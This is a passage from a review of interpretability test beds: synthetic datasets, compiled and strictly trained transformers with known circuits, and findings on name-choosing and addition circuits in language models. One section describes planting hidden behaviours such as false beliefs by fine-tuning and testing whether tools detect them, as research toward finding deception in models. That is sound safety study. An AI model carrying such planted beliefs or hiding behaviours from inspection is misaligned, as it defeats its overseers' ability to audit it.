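Here *e* is the signal that the connection carries on a normal (clean) or altered (corrupted) prompt, and the gradient ∇ₑ*L* measures how sensitive *L* is to that signal. The researchers found the most important connections for each part of a query, kept the attention heads attached to them and removed all the other heads. Recovered accuracy measures how well the model still performs. The table shows the results for the smallest model, which has 32 heads:

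| Level used in training | Level tested | Heads kept | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 85.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 19 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 78.3% |

These circuits are rather large. They include about half the heads and all the MLPs, because the researchers removed only heads. In the two larger models, the same method recovered only 5% to 10%. Their most important connections often ran through MLPs, so the method selected few heads. The researchers then kept a whole layer whenever any head in it looked important. In the 500-million-parameter model, this kept 14 of 24 layers and recovered 71.6%. In the largest model, they had to keep 14 of 16 layers, which is too much of the model to really count as a circuit.

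They also looked for circuits with SAEs and compared the heads the two methods selected. They report that the overlap was consistently higher than with randomly chosen heads. In the first layer of the smallest model, however, the random heads overlapped slightly more in one of the four comparisons (75% against 70%). When circuits contain half the heads, a large overlap is likely by chance, so agreement between the methods is weak evidence that either is right.

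The low scores in the larger models could mean that the method missed a small circuit, or that these models have no small circuit made up mainly of attention heads. *TinySQL* can't distinguish between the two because it includes the correct query but not the mechanism that produces it. Researchers can use it to show that a method's answer is incomplete, but not to find what is missing.

### Python choices in a weight-sparse network

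In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the network instead of the text. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the network has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the prompts differ only in the mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict Python equally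 well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (such as neurons) and 9 connections. In an early MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network outputs.

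The task covers only a small part of closing a string, because the network has to choose the type of quotation mark but not decide when the string should end. The task also uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Some nodes respond to other things in ordinary Python code.

Another circuit shows how a narrow task can hide a shortcut. The network must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all preceding tokens, so with *k* opening brackets among *n* tokens, the result is roughly proportional to *k*/*n*. A later head treats a high value as a sign of nesting.

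From this, Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the network write two closing brackets after a simple list, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the network writes only one. Both mistakes occurred, and the long lists also caused the complete network to make the predicted mistake. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original task, where the shortcut works.

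The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. They note that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. Their results show that networks designed to be readable have readable circuits for some narrow behaviours, but they don't show how ordinary networks handle the same code.

### School mathematics and Davis's objection

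Synthetic word problems keep much more of the generating process. In a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced iGSM, named after GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The iGSM generator builds a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then describes the graph in English. All arithmetic is modulo 23.

In one simple example, the problem is to find how many backpacks Central High has, with all arithmetic done modulo 23. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these, 30, which is 7 modulo 23. The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than 13 + 7, which gives 32, or 9. The network has to count both daypacks and messenger backpacks as backpacks, add 9 and 13 to get 22 per film studio, and multiply by 7 to get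 154, or 16.

A transformer the size of GPT-2 small solved about 99% of problems with 15 operations, the most it had seen in training, and 77% of those with 23. Ye and colleagues kept the solution patterns in the test data separate from those in training, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing them. They called the problems "highly diverse" because those with 15 operations have at least 7 billion possible solution patterns.

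Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disagreed in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), calling the problems nonsense and the claim of diversity the reverse of the truth. Nearly every sentence has the form "The number of each X's Y equals …", and because the arithmetic is modulo 23, seven children who each have 20 cookies have two cookies in total. Davis also pointed out that 7 billion patterns is not many for 15 steps, since it allows only about 4.5 choices per step (he gives 3.9, apparently a slip). By comparison, he estimates that there are more than 10⁵⁰ meaningful English sentences of 15 words.

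Davis expected the defence that iGSM is deliberately idealized, and asked why, in that case, the model shouldn't be trained on plain equations. He argued that a generator could easily produce sensible sentences and small numbers, and that the results are almost no evidence of how large language models solve real word problems. He accepted one finding, that the network usually writes the shortest solution and skips unnecessary quantities.

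The 2025 version of *Physics of Language Models* addresses part of Davis's criticism without citing him. It says that its conclusions also hold modulo 2003, and that small numbers help separate reasoning mistakes from arithmetic mistakes. It concedes that iGSM may differ greatly from the text used to train language models, but reports that GPT-4 makes similar mistakes on it.

The two sides measure different kinds of diversity. The number of solution patterns matters for ruling out memorization, and iGSM has many. Davis is right about the language, which matters for any claim about how models read ordinary problems. But the plain equations he suggests would leave out part of the task, because the network also has to learn which items belong to which category, and no single problem includes that information.

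### Natural statistics and weaker ground truth

These datasets differ most in how much researchers know about the answer and the steps behind it:

| Dataset | Known output | Recorded hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleStories | One continuation out of many | Prompt settings, which GPT-4o-mini may not have followed closely |
| TinySQL | One reference query | The table, the query and the names replaced by synonyms |
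| Python choices | The better of two tokens | Only the difference between the prompts |
| iGSM | The answer and a worked solution | The full graph of quantities |

The record behind iGSM is also useful for research on other questions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the record lets researchers automatically check each step of a model's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

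SimpleStories has the most natural statistics of the three synthetic datasets. Its phrase frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as in large collections of human text, although they reflect patterns in GPT-4o-mini's output. TinySQL is less natural because its generator fills templates from lists of 200 table names and 300 column names. Its requests are harder to read than those in any other text-to-SQL dataset the paper compares it with.

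Researchers can only partly control each feature of these datasets independently. The prompts for SimpleStories can vary topic and style separately, but changing one may also change the other in the story. In TinySQL, the average query grows from 13 tokens at the first level to 42 at the third, so a difference between levels could be due to length instead of the new commands. A researcher could test this by comparing queries of equal length from different levels.

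iGSM has the most interacting structure, but it is hard to analyze because its standard network has 12 layers. Ye and colleagues used probes to show that the network represents which quantities it will need before it starts writing. As with bracket depth, this doesn't explain how the network computes or uses that information.

For discovering circuits, the first two levels of *TinySQL* with synonyms look like the best compromise in this group, if researchers give each example several tables and state the sorting direction. For testing tools, iGSM records hidden variables better, but its wording is unnatural. The iGSM paper suggests having a language model rewrite the problems in more natural English while keeping the logic. That would answer much of Davis's criticism, but the model could change a quantity or drop a condition, so researchers would have to check each new problem against the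 original graph.

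## Can the algorithm be built into the network instead?

Researchers who need ground truth about a network's mechanism can put a known algorithm into its weights instead of hoping that training on a dataset will produce it. Setting every weight by hand, as Olah did for absolute values, is slow for an algorithm with several steps. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer.

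### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr's input language, RASP, has operations that match the parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. This program calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
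frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, so the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiled transformer has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. An MLP layer writes the marks into one of the remaining two, and an attention head in the next block writes the averages into the other. Tracr gives the selected positions much higher attention scores than the rest, so softmax divides nearly all the attention equally among them. At the third position, the head therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the marks 1, 0 and 0.

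Researchers know what every dimension in a Tracr-compiled network means, but the network is very different from a trained one. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for each variable throughout the network, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights and activations are zero. An interpretability tool could do well just by reading one dimension at a time. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

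They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. The running-fraction network still worked with six dimensions. With eight dimensions, the matrix discarded the difference between "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

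In a network that sorts numbers, however, compression changed the mechanism. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single quantity and still sorted almost perfectly. Although training penalized departures from the original network's activations, the compiler's labels no longer described the compressed network exactly.

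### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary network and train it to follow an algorithm. They first assign each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. Interchange intervention training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
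2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations assigned to that variable with those from the source.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

The third step is ordinary patching. Researchers normally use it to check an explanation after training, but here it is part of the training.

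Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1. The algorithm has one variable for each input, and the network has one neuron for each variable:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

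If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first variable gives the algorithm the source's first input and the base's second. Both are 1, so it outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". The sum passes 1 only when each neuron also receives the small contribution from the other input. The network and the algorithm give the same output for 26 of the 32 possible swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one swap raised it to 100%.

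### The loophole and the strict version

Interchange intervention training never swaps network parts that have no role in the algorithm, so those parts can still affect the output. To adapt an example from Gupta and colleagues, suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2 and the network adds up three nodes, only the first of which has a role. If the nodes output 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*, the total is always right. Swapping the first node also gives the right result, because the other two cancel. But changing the second node alone changes the answer. A tool that correctly reported this node as important would be marked wrong, because the answer key gives the node no role.

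Gupta and colleagues' strict version closes the loophole by also swapping the unassigned parts and penalizing the network if its answer is then wrong for the base input. In the example, setting the second node to its value on a source input *s* produces 3*x* + 2 + *s* − *x*, which is wrong unless *s* equals *x*. In their experiments, unassigned components often had large effects after the original training but almost none after the strict training.

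They first swapped one unassigned component at a time. This could miss two components that back each other up, because the network would still work as long as one of them was intact. In later networks, they swapped a random half of the unassigned components together.

### InterpBench: 86 networks with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85, the algorithm is a program compiled by Tracr. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

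The weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights on the running-fraction task using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinary trained network was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. This is fairly weak evidence of realism, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy its algorithm without changing the histogram. The researchers found better evidence by removing the components that a circuit-discovery method had rejected. Across different settings of the method, the strictly trained networks' accuracy after the removal had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

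Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked true connections above false ones. The best was ACDC, which patches connections one after another and removes those that matter little. Subnetwork probing instead learns which nodes or connections to keep, and edge attribution patching (EAP) is the gradient-based approximation that TinySQL's researchers used. The table compares ACDC with the other four:

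| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher on randomly chosen tasks | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, so the larger set of known circuits helped distinguish them. But the ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. Small gradients put plain EAP at a disadvantage it might not have in an ordinary network. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points, seem to avoid the problem. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results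 on the best language models, but this doesn't follow if the training caused the failure.

### How true are the known circuits?

The circuits pass the swaps used in training but fail some other tests. Setting a component outside the circuit to zero changed the output of some networks. This can happen even after the strict training, because swapping the activation of a component that always contributes the same amount has no effect. Replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing all of them at once lowered accuracy to between 53% and 97% in most networks.

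In the running-fraction network, accuracy fell to zero with an error tolerance of 0.05. It was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that removing many components at once can push any network into an unfamiliar state. That is a fair defence, but small effects that are harmless individually may also have added up.

The answer key also covers only which head or MLP computes each variable. It doesn't specify how the weights inside that component do so.

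Many of the algorithms are very simple. At least seven of the 16 tasks, such as checking whether each word has an odd number of letters, handle each token separately, so a lookup table is enough. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes ordinary language models, also describes the tasks as relatively simple because the circuits are hand-crafted. To test whether language models can explain circuit components, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels 163 components in 84 of the circuits, an average of fewer than two per circuit.

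InterpBench is still useful for finding out what kind of mistake a method makes, which researchers can't do without an answer key. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with both versions of EAP on 16 of the networks. Between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were true connections it missed, rather than false ones it added.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used the known circuits to train a second network to recognize which connections belong to a circuit, then tested it on 16 networks it hadn't seen. In the median case, it ranked a true connection above a false one 94.6% of the time, which was competitive with methods that analyze each network separately. They needed more examples than InterpBench offered, so they applied strict training to 30 more programs, but only eight of the resulting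 networks passed their check. Strict training can therefore fail even on short programs.

### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs a single task and has few features, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use the collection to test SAEs. Researchers who built on their work tried to train several known circuits into one transformer, for tasks that included checking for balanced brackets and removing repeated tokens. Each circuit had its own attention heads, but they all shared the MLPs. A token at the start of the input indicated which task to perform. The researchers hoped that individual neurons would respond to several unrelated things, as they often do in language models.

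The choice of data still mattered, although the algorithm was fixed in advance. Random bracket strings are almost never balanced, so most swaps between them leave the answer unchanged and do little to make the network follow the algorithm. The researchers added strings whose depth ends at zero but goes below it on the way, and strings whose depth never goes below zero but ends above it. Swaps between these change the answer more often.

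The researchers released the networks without training SAEs on them or testing whether the neurons had become shared. If an SAE failed to find the expected features, it would be unclear whether the SAE or the network was at fault, as with networks trained on the percolation data.

### Planted behaviours and the training lottery

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in an existing language model by fine-tuning it, then test whether a tool reveals that behaviour. They know which behaviour they planted, but not the mechanism that produces it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) investigates how much the results of such tests depend on how the behaviour was planted.

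They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, on documents that mention the behaviour indirectly, or on pairs of better and worse answers. Three more mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh changed part of the original preference data and repeated that stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally.

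A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to diagnose, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then applied four techniques:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations while the model writes, to bring out the behaviour on unrelated prompts.
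- The logit lens translates activations directly into the words they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers.

The results varied widely between training methods, even for the same behaviour at the same strength. With activation oracles and steering, the models from the seventh method were consistently among the hardest to interpret. The ranking of the other methods depended on the behaviour, the technique and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a behaviour harder to find, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to interpret than those trained on existing data. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake behaviour.

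The largest effect came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The rate was 5.6% when the original model had been trained on pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the activations. A distilled model is trained only on text in the original model's ordinary style, so it may not acquire that trace.

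A planted truth can therefore be easier to find than a learned one, because planting leaves traces. It can also be harder to find, and the small gradients in InterpBench may have made it so for EAP. Behaviours are harder to find in distilled models, but that doesn't necessarily make those models more realistic, since nobody knows how visible a naturally learned behaviour of the same strength would be. The models were also small and the behaviours harmless, so the exact figures may not hold for deception in a large model.

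Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on the same behaviour planted in several ways. Researchers could test circuits similarly by building one program into several networks with different training methods. Gupta and colleagues began this comparison by running ACDC on both compiled and strictly trained networks, and it generally found the circuit more easily in the compiled ones. Repeating this with all five circuit discovery methods would help separate the quality of each method from the effects of how the networks were built.

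## Do findings on toy tasks hold in language models?

Some findings on toy tasks hold in language models, but most of these are about parts of a computation, such as how a network represents numbers or what one kind of attention head does. Findings about complete algorithms have carried over less well. Choosing the right name in a sentence and adding two numbers are good test cases because researchers have studied both in small networks and in models trained on ordinary text.

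### A 26-head circuit for choosing a name

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task from the last section in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, presumably because other words, such as "the" or "his", could also come next.

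A simple rule solves the task: find all the names, remove the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found three main groups of attention heads that roughly follow these steps:

1. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group's attention away from "John".
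3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Two of the other groups provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspect this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads copy the name only when researchers ablate the regular ones. These backups make ablation harder to interpret, because removing one component changes what the others do.

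The evidence for individual groups of heads is good. For example, when the researchers passed a name through a name mover head's value and output matrices, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But the circuit leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did the model little harm, but removing all of them left it unable to do the task. The circuit also failed the researchers' hardest tests of completeness.

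### The same rule with two heads

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, October 2025) removed the natural language from the task. A typical sequence is "John Mary John", followed by a marker and the answer "Mary". With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. A transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs solved all of them. With a single head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

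Let *c* be the direction for the correct name and *w* the direction for the wrong one. The first head writes roughly their sum and the second roughly their difference, so the wrong name cancels:

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The match isn't exact, because the second head also writes some of the sum. Even this tiny dataset allows more than one mechanism. A network with two layers of one head each also solved the task, but its second layer depended heavily on the output of the first.

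Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated than necessary because those models have to perform many tasks. That is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the number of tasks. In the symbolic data, the repeated name always comes just before the marker, so a network can subtract the name in that position without detecting whether it is repeated. The network also doesn't have to predict that the next word should be a name. Adhikari trained on all 60 sequences, which left none for testing, so the perfect score doesn't rule out some memorization. Training the same small network on several tasks at once would test the explanation more directly.

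The two-head network, trained on the same rule without the language, lacked most of GPT-2's mechanism. A researcher who had studied only that network would have had no reason to expect S-inhibition heads or backup heads in GPT-2. The experiment shows that the rule alone doesn't require 26 heads, so GPT-2 must have the extra ones because of what else it learned or how it learned the rule.

### Are narrow prompts better than a toy model?

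Two interpretability researchers discussed online whether studying a large model on narrow prompts is any better than training a toy model on the same prompts. One doubted that GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) was much more interesting than a model trained only on IOI sentences. After reading a lot of the web text used to train such models, this researcher thought sentences of exactly this form were not very important for GPT-2.

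The other researcher said they might even prefer the toy model. In Anthropic's early days, they had studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic prompts, and had quickly found interesting patterns. Their explanation did not hold on ordinary text, where the same components did other things, often most of the time. A large model probably has many circuits in superposition, and some that are inactive on the narrow prompts may be active on other text.

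The same researcher compared a list of which proteins block which others in practice with a table of how strongly each protein binds. The list may be right for every mixture seen so far but wrong for a new one, which the table could predict. An explanation based on narrow prompts is like the list, in that it may be right for those prompts but wrong for others.

With a toy model, researchers can check an explanation on all the training data, so they can be more confident that it is true of that model. But they may have avoided superposition altogether and learned little about larger models. Adhikari's later experiment is a good example of both the advantage and the disadvantage. Researchers can answer some questions only by studying the large model itself, such as why it behaves strangely on a particular kind of prompt.

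IOI is also a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because it is so well known that an agent may recall the circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads in the published circuit, apparently from memory. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

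### Circular number representations in language models

Addition is a more direct test of whether findings carry over, because researchers had the Fourier algorithm from modular addition to look for. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number *a* approximately as a combination of these nine values:

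$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first value puts the numbers in order along a line, and each *T* adds a circle on which positions repeat every *T* numbers. The researchers call the resulting shape a helix.

In 37 + 45, for example, 37 is seven tenths of the way around the circle with period 10, and 45 is five tenths. Adding the angles gives twelve tenths, which is the same point as two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 82 hundredths. But 182 is at the same point as 82 on all four circles, so the model needs the linear part to distinguish the two numbers.

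Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J, one of the three models, on a problem with a different first number, then inserted the activation for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for PCA, a standard statistical summary of the activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order didn't work, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

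They also located the main stages in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices. A helix for *a* + *b* could result from adding angles, from something like the Pizza algorithm, or from many separate rules. Researchers still disagree about whether the Clock occurs even in one-layer networks, so the evidence doesn't justify the name.

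### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the same three models and concluded that they use many simple rules rather than a general algorithm. Individual neurons implement these rules. For example, a neuron may activate when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and raise the logits of suitable answers. Nikankin and colleagues found that these rules together explain most of the models' accuracy and are its main source from early in training. Ablating a few of the rules that apply to a given prompt lowered accuracy sharply.

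The two accounts can describe the same neuron. A neuron that activates whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activation also repeats every ten numbers, as it might if the neuron took its input from the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the actual inputs with these waves preserved about 75% of the performance. It remains unclear whether the neurons together carry out a procedure that works for any pair of numbers.

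Anthropic's work on a larger commercial model favours the heuristics. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A published review of the paper describes features that work like entries in a lookup table. One is active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. For 36 + 59, this gives the last digit of 95, but other features have to supply the 9. A complete table of last digits needs only 100 entries, so a large model has plenty of room for it.

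Multiplication seems to be similar. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports that models first learn the parts of an answer that depend on the fewest input tokens, then add more complex patterns, without learning the general method. The last digit of 47 × 86, for instance, depends only on 7 and 6.

Testing a model on longer numbers can help show whether it has learned a general procedure or a collection of rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digit of each input number was easy to read from the model's activations, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Even with a better internal representation of numbers, the model's accuracy collapsed on longer ones. This collapse is evidence that the model hadn't learned a general procedure, though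 longer numbers also test whether it can represent the inputs at all.

### What carried over from modular addition?

The circles found in small networks also appear in language models, at least as a representation. Researchers found waves in the language models' activations after finding them in small networks prompted the search. This is probably the best example of a toy task leading to a discovery in language models.

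However, a circle in a language model is weak evidence of a particular algorithm, because it may have a different origin. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic structure is common in the number representations of language models. It also cites work that found a related geometry for months and years in word2vec, a much simpler method that represents words based on the words that appear near them. Those circles can arise from patterns in text, without any need to add. In models trained from scratch on addition, whether the circles appeared depended on how numbers were split into tokens. If each number was a single token, the result also varied with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

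The closest test of the algorithm itself is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. These are cases of modular addition, such as finding the month six months after August. A network trained on addition modulo 12 would compute the answer in one step. Llama instead adds 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then converts this to 2, or February. It uses the same addition mechanism in all three domains, and the researchers isolated 28 neurons that write the periodic features.

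The one-step algorithm did not carry over even to a task equivalent to modular addition, probably because a model trained on text already has to add ordinary numbers and can reuse that mechanism, whereas a network trained only on modular addition has nothing to reuse. However, the paper covers only one model and three kinds of cycle. Wording may also matter. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) point out in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that language models often solve one version of a problem but fail on an equivalent one.

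### Circuits across training and scale

Findings in small language models seem to transfer better than findings in networks trained on toy data. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in the Pythia models, which differ in size but share training data. They examined models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training. The four tasks were IOI, completing a range of years, choosing a pronoun and making a verb agree with its subject.

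The function of individual heads changed during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over this function, and performance on IOI remained stable. The researchers then used path patching, which patches only chosen connections, to measure how much each of the three main steps in the IOI circuit contributed. The heads that directly affect the output accounted for more than 70% of the possible effect, and the scores for the other steps were generally above 50%. These figures stayed fairly steady during training and were also high in the larger models.

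The circuits weren't identical, though. The smallest of these models to learn IOI didn't use duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Heads that lower the score of repeated words hurt GPT-2's performance on IOI but helped Pythia's, where they lowered the score of the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A score of 50% also means that the models may reach the answer in other ways to a large extent.

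Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms. They studied only one family of models, and their circuit analysis stopped at 2.8 billion parameters. Later work gives some support to the idea that a computation can stay the same when the components that perform it change. For example, Makou and colleagues' circuits for copying a word looked different but shared a core. The results on addition suggest more caution about changes in architecture. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama uses a different kind of MLP.

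### The case against toy problems

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and a failure to scale up had made mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. He thinks toy problems are importantly easier because a person can work out by hand what a tiny network does, while explaining a large one will require automatic methods. He compares analyzing tiny networks by hand to writing simple programs by hand as part of a project to make computers write programs. He also expected toy research to lead eventually to competitive engineering tools, but saw no clear trend in that direction after about six years of work on circuits.

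Casper also objected that a circuit that performs a task on its own doesn't necessarily do so inside the full network. Researchers have shown that they can make a random, untrained network perform a task just by deleting some of its weights. The objection applies to any circuit whose main evidence is that it still works after researchers remove the rest of the network.

He called his own two challenges, in which solvers had to recover a hidden labelling rule, "completely toy" and wrote that future challenges shouldn't be toy problems.

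Neel Nanda, who made the original case for algorithmic tasks in 2022, has since moved his team at Google DeepMind away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In late 2025, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tracking progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It suggests trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes this as a focus on today's models.

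*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that curiosity-driven work can be very effective, but advises researchers to set a time limit, begin in a setting that is likely to be useful, and check the results on a proxy task. The last two conditions would be hard to meet in a study of modular addition, but could be easier to meet in one that uses a toy dataset to expose a flaw in a widely used tool.

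### The case for toy problems

Defenders can point out that toy problems take few resources and isolate one difficulty at a time. One reader replied to Casper that they are especially useful for new methods, which rarely work well enough at first to justify a large experiment. Researchers can discard the methods that don't scale. Another reader noted that toy problems have led to useful theories in many other sciences. Casper agreed, but said this doesn't show that this kind of research is especially useful for safety.

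The strongest argument for toy tasks is that researchers need controlled systems to learn what counts as an explanation. In Casper's second challenge, for example, the solvers argued that the transformer had never learned his rule. Researchers could detect this mismatch only because Casper had written down the rule. In a language model, a researcher could easily mistake the rule they expected for the one the model learned.

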